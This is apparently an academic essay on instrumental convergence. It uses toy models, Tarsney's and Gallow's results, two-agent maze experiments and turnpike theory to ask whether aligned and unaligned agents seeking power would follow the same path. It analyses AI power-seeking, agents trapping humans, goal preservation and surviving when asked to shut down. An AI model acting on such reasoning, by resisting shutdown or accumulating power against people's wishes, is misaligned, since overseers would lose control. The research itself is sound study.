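Having more options makes an agent's first step easier to predict but its destination harder to predict. Suppose two agents each start in a hall with two doors. One door opens on a landing with n end states, and the other leads to a single end state. Both agents maximise average reward, and each agent's reward for each end state is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. A tie for the best end state then has probability zero, as Turner and colleagues prove in general form. Each agent therefore has exactly one best end state, which is equally likely to be any of the n+1.

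The agents choose the same door if their best end states are both on the landing or both behind the other door:

P(same door) = (n/(n+1))² + (1/(n+1))² = (n²+1)/(n+1)²

They choose the same end state with probability

P(same end state) = 1/(n+1)

because, whichever end state the first agent wants, the second has one chance in n+1 of wanting it too. Neither formula depends on the shape of the distribution, since only the ranking of the end states matters.

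The imitation loss does depend on the shape of the reward distribution. If rewards are uniform on 0 to 1, the best of m draws is worth m/(m+1) on average. An end state that another agent chose for its own reasons is a random draw for the imitator, so it is worth 1/2 on average. The table gives the average loss from copying the other agent only through its first door, and from copying it to its end state.

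| End states on the landing (n) | Same door | Same end state | Loss from copying the first door | Loss from copying to the end state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.49 |

With 99 end states on the landing, the two agents almost always open the same door and almost never end up in the same place. Adding rooms to the landing makes them more likely to open the same door but less likely to finish in the same room, because an agent enters the landing to choose from what is there, and two agents with different goals choose differently. The share of goals that favour a door is therefore good evidence about the first step, but in this building a higher share for the landing makes a common path less likely.

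The losses follow the same pattern. For n = 9, the other agent opens the landing door nine times in ten, and the imitator loses only 0.009 on average by following it. One time in ten the other agent opens the other door, and the imitator loses 0.41 by following. The average loss across both cases is about 0.05. Copying one step loses little because the imitator is usually still free to choose afterward, a freedom it gives up when it copies the whole path, so that loss is larger.

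Seeing two agents open the same door is also poor evidence that their goals are alike. Suppose again that n = 9, and that the goals are exactly opposed, so the second agent's reward for each end state is 1 minus the first agent's. Each agent's best end state is then the other's worst. Both agents open the landing door unless the first agent's best or worst end state is behind the other door, which gives a probability of 0.80. This is the minimum that 2p − 1 allows when p is 0.9. Agents with independent goals open the same door with probability 0.82, and agents with identical goals always do. The same first move therefore barely helps an observer tell independent goals from opposed ones, although opposed agents never finish in the same end state.

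### A corridor with exits

In the landing-and-doors example, the agents share a prefix of at most one step before they choose their destinations. A longer shared prefix requires a longer stretch in which walking on is optimal for most goals. One example is a corridor with ten exits along it, each leading to an end state, and 90 more end states at the far end. At each exit, an agent can leave or walk on, and it can never walk back. As before, the agents maximise average reward and every reward is an independent draw.

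Each agent's best end state is equally likely to be any of the hundred, so each agent walks the whole corridor with probability 0.9, and both do so with probability 0.81. On average, they pass 8.9 of the ten exits together. Because each exit is best for a different 1% of goals, the formula 1 − k(1−p) gives the exact share of goals for which an agent walks the whole corridor, 1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.9, rather than only a minimum.

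Now suppose one agent follows the other to the far end and only then pursues its own goal. With rewards uniform on 0 to 1, it began with the best of 100 draws and is left with the best of 90. Its expected loss is

100/101 − 90/91 ≈ 0.001

If one agent instead follows the other into its end state, the expected loss is 100/101 − 1/2, or about 0.49. Nearly all the expected loss from copying comes from this last step.

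The measures of overlap differ sharply for a pair of agents whose paths separate at the far end. Their shared prefix is ten steps, and their imitation loss over it averages 0.001. Someone who looked only at the prefix might take them for near copies. But the distance between them is 1, since they maximise average reward and end up in different places, so someone who looked only at the distance would conclude that they had nothing in common.

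The figure of 0.001 assumes that the other agent walks the whole corridor. One time in ten it turns off early, and an imitator that follows it through the exit loses 0.49 on average. The overall expected loss is therefore about 0.05, nearly fifty times as much. An imitator can avoid this by following only while the other agent stays in the corridor, but then it must distinguish steps that keep options open from steps that close them. This is easy in a building but may be hard when a rival buys a power station, which could serve many later plans or be the last thing the rival's plan requires.

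The loss also depends on how an agent's rewards are spread. Under a uniform distribution, the best of 90 rooms is almost as good as the best of 100. If an agent instead values one end state at 1 and the other 99 at 0, and the valued one is equally likely to be any of the hundred, the agent still walks the whole corridor with probability 0.9. But it now loses 0.1 on average by copying another agent to the far end, because one time in ten it walks past the one end state it values. Tarsney calls such agents "hard to please", in contrast to "easy to please" agents, which find nearly every outcome close to the best. An agent that valued one end state at 0 and the rest at 1 would lose nothing by copying to the far end, and only 0.01 on average by copying into the other agent's end state.

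Walking the whole corridor is best for nine goals in ten, both with uniform rewards and with a single valued end state. But an agent that follows another to the far end loses about 0.001 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The share of goals that favour a path therefore does not determine how much an agent loses by following another along it. For an aligned agent, the loss would depend on whether people's wishes are easy or hard to satisfy. If those wishes include something irreplaceable, such as the survival of a particular place, the agent is like one with a single room it must not walk past.

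### An early fork

The long shared prefix in the corridor depends on where the building divides. Suppose the building has the same hundred end states, but the corridor forks at its entrance into two branches, each with five exits and 45 end states at its far end. Nine goals in ten still lead an agent past every exit on its way, so the number of goals that favour walking on over leaving is unchanged.

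Two agents, however, separate at the first step half the time, because their best end states lie in different branches. They walk the whole of the same branch with probability 2 × 0.45², or about 0.41, and on average pass 2.2 of five exits together. In the single corridor, the corresponding figures were 0.81 and 8.9 of ten. If the fork came after the exits, the prefix would be as long as it was in the single corridor. Moving the fork therefore changes how far the agents travel together without changing the number of end states or the share of goals that favour passing every exit.

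More branches shorten the shared prefix further. With ten branches, each containing one exit and nine end states beyond it, nine goals in ten still lead an agent past the exit, but two agents enter the same branch only one time in ten and both walk the whole of it with probability 0.08.

The fork affects imitation loss less than it affects the prefix. An agent with uniform rewards that follows another into one of two branches can still reach the best of 50 end states, and loses about 0.01 on average. With ten branches, it can reach the best of 10 and loses about 0.08. So an aligned agent could sometimes follow a rival down a branch it would not have chosen and still find an end state nearly as good. A hard-to-please agent could not count on this, because it would lose 0.5 on average at a fork with two branches and 0.9 at one with ten.

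Which of these buildings resembles a competition for influence is an empirical question. If money, computers and energy are useful for almost any later plan, and an agent can put off pursuing its particular plan until it has them, the exits and forks are far along the corridor. If the first investments commit an agent to one kind of industry, one set of allies or one attitude to other people's property, the fork is near the entrance.

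### Two agents in the same maze

In every calculation so far, each agent walks through its own copy of the building. Competing agents share one building, so a step that is good for each of them separately may not be available to both. Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, describes computer experiments in which a "human" and an "AI" share a maze of 31 cells. The human first learns its best policies for many reward functions with no AI present. Harris then freezes those policies and lets the AI learn its best response to each one. A two-agent version of POWER measures the average value that each agent can expect from every combination of their positions.

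The agents' rewards were drawn independently and uniformly, much as in the examples above, but positions that gave the AI more POWER tended to give the human less. Harris calls this pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default". Both agents had more POWER at junctions when they planned only a short way ahead, but the human had less when the AI was at a junction. Counting which cells are useful to most goals would therefore have shown the two agents favoring the same cells, even though each agent's success left the other worse off or, at best, no better off.

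In the first experiments, the agents could occupy the same cell. When Harris forbade this, the effect depended on how far ahead the agents planned. Short-sighted agents became less opposed, because both had less POWER when next to each other, which gave them a common reason to keep apart. Far-sighted agents became more opposed, because the AI's POWER was highest where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, an advantage it could gain only by disadvantaging the human.

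Part of the conflict comes from the design of the experiments. Rewards depend on the combination of both agents' positions, so each move by the AI changes the value of every cell to the human, even if neither agent blocks the other. The human also never learns to respond to the AI, whereas strategy-stealing depends on people and their aligned systems being able to watch a rival and adapt. Harris presents the results as existence proofs based on selected examples and does not claim to have measured how common such conflict is.

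The experiments point to a disadvantage for the corridor's imitator that the figure of 0.001 leaves out. That figure assumes the imitator finds all 90 end states open when it reaches the far end. If the agent in front can lock doors as it passes, or stand in a passage too narrow for two, the imitator may take every step its rival took and still have fewer end states to choose from.

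## Checking whether an option is better for every goal

Two agents may disagree about a step even if almost every goal favours it. But if the step is best for every goal, it is best for both agents, and we don't need to know how their goals are related. Tarsney gives conditions under which one option is better than another for every goal. They are strict, and he thinks real choices will rarely, if ever, meet them exactly.

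### Options as sets of lotteries

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some nodes, and a chance event with known probabilities determines it at others. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A utility function gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises expected utility. Only final outcomes have utility, and there is no discount rate, so the description of an outcome must include everything the agent cares about, such as delay or the means it used.

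A strategy specifies what the agent does at each choice node, and may choose at random. Each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. At each node, the agent has a set of lotteries to choose from, and the node is worth as much to it as the best lottery in that set. In the house, an agent in the corridor can choose any lottery over the library, the kitchen and the workshop, while an agent in the closet has only one lottery, which gives the closet probability 1.

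Tarsney models ignorance about an agent's goal by drawing its utility function at random from a distribution that meets three conditions. First, swapping utilities between outcomes must not change how likely a utility function is, as with the orbits of Turner and colleagues. Second, every region of the space of utility functions must have nonzero probability. Third, the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally must be zero, since such an agent effectively has no goal.

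A ranking of options is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two options as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked option, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each property must hold under every distribution that meets the conditions. A ranking can be strictly convergent even if only 50.1 percent of agents choose the higher-ranked option, which guarantees agreement in only 0.2 percent of pairs of agents. Only absolute convergence is enough to predict what two particular agents will choose.

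### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney understands power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries, and he makes "wider" precise in four ways.

| Relation | What the more powerful option offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other option offers, and others besides | Strict, not absolute (Proposition 1) |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other offers, with room to shift probability in any direction from each | Absolute (Proposition 2) |
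| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | Weak only (Proposition 3) |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | Strict, not absolute (Proposition 4) |

Under inclusion, no agent does worse with the larger set, because it can still pick any lottery it would have picked from the smaller one. Some agents do strictly better, because for any lottery outside the smaller set, there is a utility function that ranks it above everything inside, and this ranking survives small changes to the function. Other agents are indifferent between the two sets because their favourite lottery is already in the smaller one, so inclusion is not absolutely convergent.

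This indifference does little harm to strategy-stealing. If a rival chooses the larger set, an aligned agent can copy that choice with zero imitation loss, whatever the two goals are. The agents may still choose differently, but because the larger set includes the smaller one, neither loses by choosing the larger set.

Tarsney argues that several of the means on Bostrom's list roughly fit these relations. A destroyed agent has one lottery left, the one the world produces without it. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival offers everything that destruction does and usually more. Free information is similar, because an agent that has learned something can still act as if it had not. Money, energy and computers come close to interiority if they help with any end at all, though Tarsney calls this connection more tenuous. He describes the argument about survival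 as slightly idealised. This matters for an aligned agent because, if people have asked it to shut down, staying on and doing nothing is a different outcome from obeying them.

Interiority is the relation that settles the matter for every pair. With three outcomes, we can draw each lottery as a point in a triangle whose corners are the certain outcomes. A set lies in the interior of another if, from each of its points, an agent with the larger set can move a little way in every direction. Let ℓ be the lottery some agent likes best in the smaller set, b its favourite outcome and w its least favourite. The larger set also contains a lottery that differs from ℓ only in moving a small probability ε from w to b. This raises the agent's expected utility by

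ε · (u(b) − u(w))

which is above zero unless the agent values all outcomes equally. The argument works for any b and w, so every agent with a goal strictly prefers the larger set, each for the sake of a different lottery.

For example, if the agent does nothing, a piece of land will become a forest, a farm or a solar plant, each with probability 1/3. With more computers, the agent could move up to ten percentage points of probability from any of these outcomes to any other. An agent that values only the solar plant would raise its expected utility from 0.33 to 0.43. An agent that values the solar plant and the forest equally, and the farm not at all, would go from 0.67 to 0.77. Both want the computers, as would any other agent that cares which of the three the land becomes.

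The two agents may no longer agree if trying to get the computers is risky. Suppose an attempt fails with probability p, and failure turns the land into a farm, which is worth 0 to both agents. Tarsney points out that under interiority every agent with a goal will accept some risk of this kind, but how much depends on the goal. The agent that values only the solar plant makes the attempt if p is below 3/13, or about 23 percent. The agent that would also accept a forest has more to lose, and makes the attempt only if p is below 3/23, or about 13 percent. At a risk of 18 percent, only the first agent tries to get the computers.

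Interiority also fails whenever the smaller set lets the agent rule out some outcome completely. A lottery that gives an outcome zero probability lies on the edge of the triangle, and the agent cannot make that outcome any less likely. If an aligned agent cares only about keeping a particular valley dry and can already guarantee this, more power adds nothing to its expected utility.

The relations that allow relabelling apply to more choices but guarantee less. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives three outcomes probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into one of the lower ones, so going down gives more power under permuted inclusion. But every agent that prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, and every agent with the opposite preference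 goes down.

Permuted interiority does make goals more likely to favour the more powerful option. Some goals are almost evenly balanced between the smaller set and its relabelled copy, and the extra lotteries around the copy make the larger set better for them. Other goals still favour the smaller set. Suppose the smaller set contains one lottery, which gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The larger set starts from probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and lets the agent shift up to 0.05 between any two outcomes. An agent that wants only the first outcome takes the smaller set, which gives it a 0.6 chance of that outcome instead of at most 0.15.

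In the house, the corridor gives an agent more power than the closet does only if we relabel the outcomes, so an agent that wants the closet can be right to stay out of the corridor.

### Two kinds of power over four outcomes

Many options are not ranked by any of these relations, and Tarsney proves that no better definition of power could fill all the gaps. His Proposition 5 shows that if a ranking covers every pair of options, it cannot be even weakly convergent. The proof uses a choice that works for any number of outcomes from three upwards. With four outcomes, the choice is between a veto and a boost:

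- With the veto, the agent rules out one outcome, and the other three each have probability 1/3.
- With the boost, the agent raises one outcome to probability 1/2, and the other three each have probability 1/6.

An agent content with every outcome but one uses the veto on the bad outcome and gets an expected utility of 1. The boost would give it at most 5/6, because the bad outcome would keep a probability of 1/6. An agent that wants a single outcome gets 1/2 from the boost and only 1/3 from the veto. A random agent therefore almost certainly takes the veto if nearly all the agents in the distribution are of the first kind, and the boost if nearly all are of the second. Both distributions can meet Tarsney's three conditions, so any ranking of the veto and the boost is wrong for one of them.

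For goals between these extremes, we can write the utilities in order from worst to best as u₁, u₂, u₃ and u₄. The veto is worth (u₂ + u₃ + u₄)/3 and the boost (u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + 3u₄)/6, so the veto is better exactly when

u₂ + u₃ > u₁ + u₄

An agent therefore takes the veto if its two middle outcomes are worth more in total than its best and worst outcomes. The two agents at the extremes would each lose 1/6 by copying the other, which is the largest possible loss for any goal with utilities between 0 and 1.

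Tarsney considers one natural measure of power. To compute it, we find the highest probability the agent can give each possible set of outcomes, then average these probabilities. The veto and the boost both score 31/48, so they are equally powerful by this measure. Yet each of the two agents would give something up to have one option rather than the other.

The difference could matter for an aligned agent and an unaligned rival. If the people the aligned agent serves mainly want to avoid a few disasters, it will look for ways to prevent them, such as defences and agreements. A rival that cares only about calculating digits of pi will look for ways to get that one result. Both would be seeking power, but either might have little use for what the other acquires.

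### Near-absolute power

Some positions are attractive to any agent, whatever kind of power it wants. One is what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any possible lottery, so no other position offers it higher expected utility. Absolute power is probably unattainable, but expected utility changes continuously with the set of available lotteries, so the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and that it may reveal little about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals cannot hope to gain it.

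He makes exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good without seeking power and for cases where seeking it has very serious downsides. Suppose an attempt at near-absolute power succeeds with probability 0.6, and either of two agents would get a utility of 0.99 from success and 0 from failure. The expected utility of the attempt is then about 0.59. An unaligned agent that expects 0.05 from doing nothing will make the attempt, but an aligned agent that expects 0.9, because people's lives are already going well by their own standards, will not. Both would accept near-absolute power if it were simply given to them, though two agents with different goals could not both hold it.

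Tarsney also leaves aside agents that are averse to seeking power as such. He says that if an agent can have an arbitrarily strong aversion to some kind of action, no means can be absolutely convergent. He thinks weak and strict convergence might still hold, because someone who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to power-seeking than an attraction to it. But we do have a reason to expect the aversion in an aligned agent, since many people would not want their AI systems to take power even for good ends. The aversion is therefore likely to appear in the aligned agent but not in the other one.

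### Random desires and single plans

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), starts from similar ignorance about goals and reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are a random function that assigns a number to each possible world, or complete way things might turn out. By his Proposition 1, for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires make the first more rational and infinitely many others make the second more rational. This is because reversing the sign of every number in a desire that favours one act produces a desire that favours the other.

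This is consistent with Tarsney's result about interiority, because Tarsney compares sets of lotteries and Gallow compares single acts. A set can be better for every goal because agents with different goals pick different lotteries from it, but no single plan can be better for every goal than another plan with different expected consequences. A result about every goal can therefore show that two agents will want the same position, but not that they will follow the same plan once in it.

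To get probabilities, Gallow assumes that every world has the same expected value to the agent, that values above and below this average are equally likely, and that the value of one world is independent of the value of another. His Proposition 3, which follows from the same reversal of signs, is that for any two acts, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best, and Gallow finds three biases.

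One is a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Here Gallow also assumes that every world's value follows the same normal distribution. The spread of an act's expected utility is then proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its consequences. That square root is 1 for an act with a certain result and 1/2 for an act that leads to each of four worlds with equal probability. An act with a wider spread is more likely to be the best and more likely to be the worst. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the chances of being chosen are 38, 33 and 29 percent. Two agents with independent desires would choose the same act 33.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent without the bias.

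Gallow also proves that each of n acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ probability of being chosen if no world could result from more than one of them. With three acts, each has at least a 25 percent chance, so none can have more than 50 percent. If two agents' desires may be connected in any way, the chance that they choose the same act could then be zero.

Another bias favours keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between a and b, and changing its desires now would lead it to choose a. It then compares the world in which it changes its desires and gets a with the better of the two worlds in which it keeps them. Gallow claims only that the agent is more than 50 percent likely to keep its desires, but the probability is 2/3 if the values of the three worlds are independent draws from one distribution. If two agents with different goals shared this bias, their goals would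 tend to stay different. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* challenges the idea behind the bias, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

The last bias favours choices that lead to more choices. In Gallow's example, an agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. He says the probability that today's prize is better than all the later ones is "far less than 50%". If there are ten prizes, including today's, and their values are drawn independently from one distribution, that probability is 10 percent, so the agent waits nine times in ten.

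The cause of this bias depends on how an agent chooses over time. A resolute agent picks a complete plan at the start and keeps to it, and most of the available plans begin with waiting. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will choose later and compares today's prize with the best it can expect if it waits. Gallow finds the bias in both kinds of agent but sees no reason to expect it to be equally strong.

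Having more choices does not necessarily make an agent safer. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stay safe and end the game or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. If the game allows at most ten rounds, the agent has eleven possible plans, and ten of them begin with playing a round. A resolute agent that is equally likely to adopt any of these plans would therefore play the first round with probability 10/11.

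### Whether random goals favour resources

Gallow denies that we should think an agent with random desires is more likely than not to acquire resources, improve its own cognition, develop technology or protect its life. None of his three biases reliably favours these means. Better technology and a stronger mind may have unpredictable results, and so leave more to chance. Like Thorstad, Gallow separates what would help an agent from what it will pursue, but his reason is that pursuing something helpful can have drawbacks. A billion dollars would help him, but he does not value the money more than the time it would take to make it. If an agent wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, collecting resources would delay the delivery. Someone might reply that acquiring resources would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something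 the agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small already assumes something about its desires.

When Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, a reader described an environment in which an agent could begin by improving its technology or gaining resources, and expected most random goals to favour doing so. Gallow replied that there are two opposing biases. More plans may begin that way, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and he did not know which bias would be stronger. The reader objected that Proposition 3 addresses the wrong question, because an agent can be equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans even when nearly all the best plans begin by improving technology. To remove both biases, the reader suggested an environment without chance in which improving technology does not change the number of available actions.

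A small model of that kind shows what the reader's conclusion depends on. An agent on a straight road has ten steps. At each step it moves one metre left or right, but it can instead spend the first step building a vehicle that makes every later move ten metres. 512 routes begin by going left, 512 by going right and 512 by building the vehicle. If each route has an independent value, as Gallow assumes, building the vehicle has a 1/3 probability of being the best first step, the same as going left or going right.

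Now suppose the agent wants to finish as close as possible to a favourite spot, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 90 metres left to 90 metres right. The vehicle gets it closer whenever the spot is more than 20 metres away, which is 78 percent of the time. Walking is strictly better for only 10 percent of goals. The road and moves are the same as before, but the agent's goals now give similar values to similar outcomes.

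Other readers of the draft objected more generally that an agent is likely to value similar worlds similarly. This is a serious objection to Gallow's odds. It also applies to Tarsney's weak and strict convergence, since his random agents are just as likely to have the utilities of any two outcomes swapped. It does not affect his result about interiority, which holds for every goal, however we draw it. Even where the objection succeeds, it supports only the claim that agents with different goals can start the same way. For example, an agent that wants to be 90 metres to the left and one that wants to be 90 metres to the right both build the vehicle, then drive in opposite directions.

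### Assumptions that separate the two authors

In the choice between the veto and the boost, reflecting every utility about the average turns each goal that favours the veto into one that favours the boost. Gallow's assumptions about the distribution of desires make a goal and its reflection equally likely, so a goal is as likely to favour the veto as the boost. Tarsney does not assume that high and low values are equally likely, so the chance that a goal favours the veto may be anything from nearly 0 to nearly 1. We can tell what a particular aligned agent would choose from its four utilities, but not from either of these results.

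A deeper difference is how finely the two authors describe outcomes. Gallow argues that real decisions are "grand world decisions", in which the description of a world includes which act the agent chose. Even an agent that cares about digits of pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to gather resources. Gallow's Proposition 2 shows that in a grand world decision, every available act is uniquely best for infinitely many desires, so no act can be better for every goal.

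In Tarsney's terms, two acts in such a decision lead to sets of lotteries with no outcome in common, so neither set can include the other. His propositions about inclusion and interiority are still true, but they do not apply to the choice. The two relations that allow relabelling may still hold, but neither is absolutely convergent. Tarsney sees a related problem with absolute power, which he says is arguably impossible if we distinguish outcomes finely enough.

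In Turner's example of college and trade school, whether one option includes everything the other offers depends on how the outcomes are described. Trade school leaves all three careers open, and college only two. If only the final career matters, trade school includes everything college offers, and no goal favours going straight to college. If the time lost by going to trade school first also matters, starting a college career early is an outcome that trade school cannot provide, and going straight to college can be better for most goals.

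Tarsney replies indirectly to another of Gallow's criticisms, that the thesis becomes trivial if power means the ability to pursue one's ends without cost. Gallow writes that cost-free birthday candles are valuable in that sense too. Tarsney accepts that his first two propositions are elementary but thinks they still matter, partly because they show that an agent will sometimes give something up or take risks to gain power. As the land example shows, though, how much each agent will give up depends on its goal.

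When we compare two particular agents, we need to describe outcomes only in as much detail as either agent's goal requires. If neither agent cares how it obtained its computers, we can leave that out, and one option's outcomes may include all of the other's. But most people care whether an AI system bought its computers or stole them, so an aligned agent's outcomes have to record the difference. The outcomes of stealing a thousand computers then don't include any of the outcomes of buying a hundred, even if the stolen computers could do everything the bought ones could. For an unaligned agent that doesn't care about the difference, the larger set of outcomes may still include the smaller one.

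## Checking whether two goals share a path of accumulation

An aligned agent and an unaligned one may want the same position and still reach it by different routes. The best evidence that agents with different goals can take nearly the same route comes from turnpike theory in economics, which studies how an economy should grow over a long plan. Its main theorem shows that planners who want to end with different stocks of goods can hold nearly the same stocks for almost the whole plan. The closest counterpart in AI safety research, the model of resource acquisition in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), supports a much weaker conclusion.

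### The fastest way to grow

In a 1958 book, the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow asked how a planner should build up capital if only the final stocks matter. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) quotes their answer, which compares growth to a car journey. The best route between two nearby towns may use only minor roads, but between distant towns "it will always pay to get on to the turnpike", or motorway, even if this adds some distance at each end.

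The turnpike in this comparison is a set of proportions between goods in an economy described by the mathematician John von Neumann. The economy is closed, meaning it produces all its own inputs, and has constant returns, meaning that doubling every input doubles every output. Growth is balanced if every stock grows by the same factor in each period, which keeps the proportions fixed. On a graph with one axis for each good, balanced growth follows a straight line from the origin. Economists call the line with the fastest growth the von Neumann ray.

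For example, imagine an economy that has only computers and power stations. In each period, the economy uses up its stock and produces new units, which the planner can divide between the two goods in any proportion. A stock of c computers and e power stations produces 3√(ce) new units. A stock of 100 units therefore produces 150 if 50 of them are computers, 120 if 80 are, and only 71 if 94 are. On the ray, the two goods are equal in number and the economy grows by half in each period.

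Suppose two planners start with 50 of each good and have ten periods. One wants to finish with four computers for every power station, and the other wants the reverse ratio. A planner that moved to its preferred mix at once and kept it would finish with about 774 units. A planner that kept the goods equal until the last period, and only then divided the output as it preferred, would finish with about 5,767. The two planners therefore do the same thing for nine periods and differ only in how they divide the output of the tenth, so either could copy the other's first nine periods with no imitation loss.

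### How long planners can stay off the ray

SAET (2022), a society of economic theorists, quotes Samuelson's remark that the idea remained a conjecture until Roy Radner's paper of 1961. *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal* (Radner, 1973) is a reprint of that paper. Radner proved that, under certain conditions, every best path stays close to the ray except in a limited number of periods, and that this number does not depend on the length of the plan. If d(t) is the distance between the economy's proportions in period t and those of the ray, then for every tolerance ε there is a number N(ε) such that

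(number of periods with d(t) > ε) ≤ N(ε), for a plan of any length

Radner's proof measures how much value a path loses in each period it spends away from the ray. In the example economy, the value of a stock is simply the number of units in it. Suppose the planners start with 94 computers and 6 power stations, and count a stock as near the ray if computers make up between 30 and 70 percent of it. A period that begins outside this range achieves at most 91.7 percent of the growth possible on the ray. A planner can always accept the poor first period, which achieves 47.5 percent, and stay on the ray from then on. The best plan must do at least as well, so if n of its periods begin outside the range,

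0.917ⁿ ≥ 0.475

which means that n is at most 8. The length of the plan does not appear in the inequality.

Each planner is therefore near the ray in at least 92 periods of a 100-period plan. Even if the two are never away from it in the same period, both are near it in at least 84 periods. In a 1,000-period plan, both are near it in at least 984.

The best plan in this economy is outside the range only in the first period, which is fewer periods than the bound allows. The bound also covers planners who make mistakes. A planner that finishes with at least half of what the comparison plan yields can be outside the range in at most 16 periods.

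The guarantee is weaker if "near" is defined more strictly. If computers must make up between 45 and 55 percent of the stock, the argument allows each planner up to 148 exceptions. The planners are then guaranteed 704 periods in common in a plan of 1,000 periods, but none in a plan of 100.

The bound limits how many exceptions there are but does not show when they occur, and their timing affects the length of a shared prefix. *Turnpike Theory* (McKenzie, 1976) brought together several kinds of turnpike result. According to *Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry* (Khan and Piazza, 2009), McKenzie distinguished early, middle and late turnpikes. In a middle turnpike, paths may start and end with different stocks but come close together in between. In a late turnpike, paths without a fixed end approach each other in the distant future. An early turnpike is closest to the shared-path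 claim, because paths that start from the same stocks but aim at different final stocks stay close together in the early periods.

### What the planners must have in common

Both planners in these theorems can use the same technology. An aligned agent that refuses some method of production, such as building a dam that floods an inhabited valley, has fewer methods to choose from, so the ray of its economy may have different proportions and slower growth. The refusal makes no difference if the fastest-growing mix of methods does not include the one it refuses.

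The technology may change during the plan if it changes in the same way for both planners. McKenzie's 1976 theorems cover economies that change over time, though without uncertainty, and do not require a best path of balanced growth. In *A Twisted Turnpike*, Keeler (1970) found that under some conditions the range of prices consistent with efficient growth shrinks towards a single set of prices. Efficient planners with different final aims would then come to agree on what each good is worth as an input.

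One of the two conditions Radner names as the most restrictive is that a single direction of growth must be the most profitable at the prices that go with the ray. Suppose the example economy could use either solar or gas power stations, and both were equally productive. The fastest growth would still require half the stock to be computers, but the other half could be any mix of solar and gas. For cases like this, McKenzie (1963) proved in *Turnpike Theorems for a Generalized Leontief Model* that efficient paths approach a "facet", a flat set of production possibilities that contains the ray. The economist Emil Panek calls such a set a "multilane turnpike". In his model, a best path that reaches it stays there, except possibly in the last period.

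Two agents can both grow at the maximum rate even if one builds only solar stations and the other only gas. Their stocks differ throughout, but this doesn't undermine strategy-stealing, because an aligned agent that prefers solar can choose it without growing more slowly. If gas were slightly more productive, there would be only one fastest mix, and an agent that refused gas would grow more slowly.

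Radner also requires the planner's preferences over final stocks to be homogeneous, so a change of scale does not alter how the planner ranks different mixes. This excludes planners who want a fixed amount. An agent that wants exactly 100 computers can have them after one period if it starts with 50 of each good. It then has no reason to keep growing, while a planner that always wants more would stay on the ray.

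The plan must also be long enough, and how long depends on the speed of growth. According to a related theorem in finance, investors with different attitudes to risk hold nearly the same portfolio now if their horizon is distant and their attitudes become alike at very large wealth. *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment and Consumption Model* (2018) gives numerical examples in which this holds only at very long horizons when interest rates are low. Convergence is faster at higher rates because wealth sooner reaches the size at which the investors' attitudes are alike. Investors whose attitudes would still differ at very large wealth have no such reason to hold the same portfolio.

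### Goals that concern the whole path

The agents in Radner's theorem do not care what happens before the end. If an agent values conditions along the way, the turnpike itself depends on its goal. Trélat and Zuazua show this in a model where an agent steers a system from a fixed start x₀ to a fixed end x₁ in time T. At every moment it pays a cost that rises with the distance between the present state and the state it prefers, and another cost for the effort of steering. Their bound on the distance from the turnpike x̄ includes the inequality

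‖x(t) − x̄‖ ≤ C(‖x₀ − x̄‖ + ‖x₁ − x̄‖)(e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t)))

where C and ν are positive constants that do not depend on T, x₀ or x₁. The term e^(−νt) shrinks as the agent leaves the start behind, and e^(−ν(T−t)) is large only near the end. The system therefore stays very close to the turnpike in between.

The turnpike in this model is the best steady state, meaning the state with the lowest running cost among those where the system can rest. Agents with different running costs can therefore have different turnpikes. For example, suppose two agents each control a position x on a line, with running cost (x − a)² + u², where a is the preferred position and u is the speed. One agent prefers a = 1 and the other a = −1. Both start at 0 and must return there after 100 units of time. Each is within 0.01 of its preferred position after five units and stays that close until about five units before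 the end. The agents therefore spend about 90 percent of the plan almost 2 units apart, even though they start and end at the same place.

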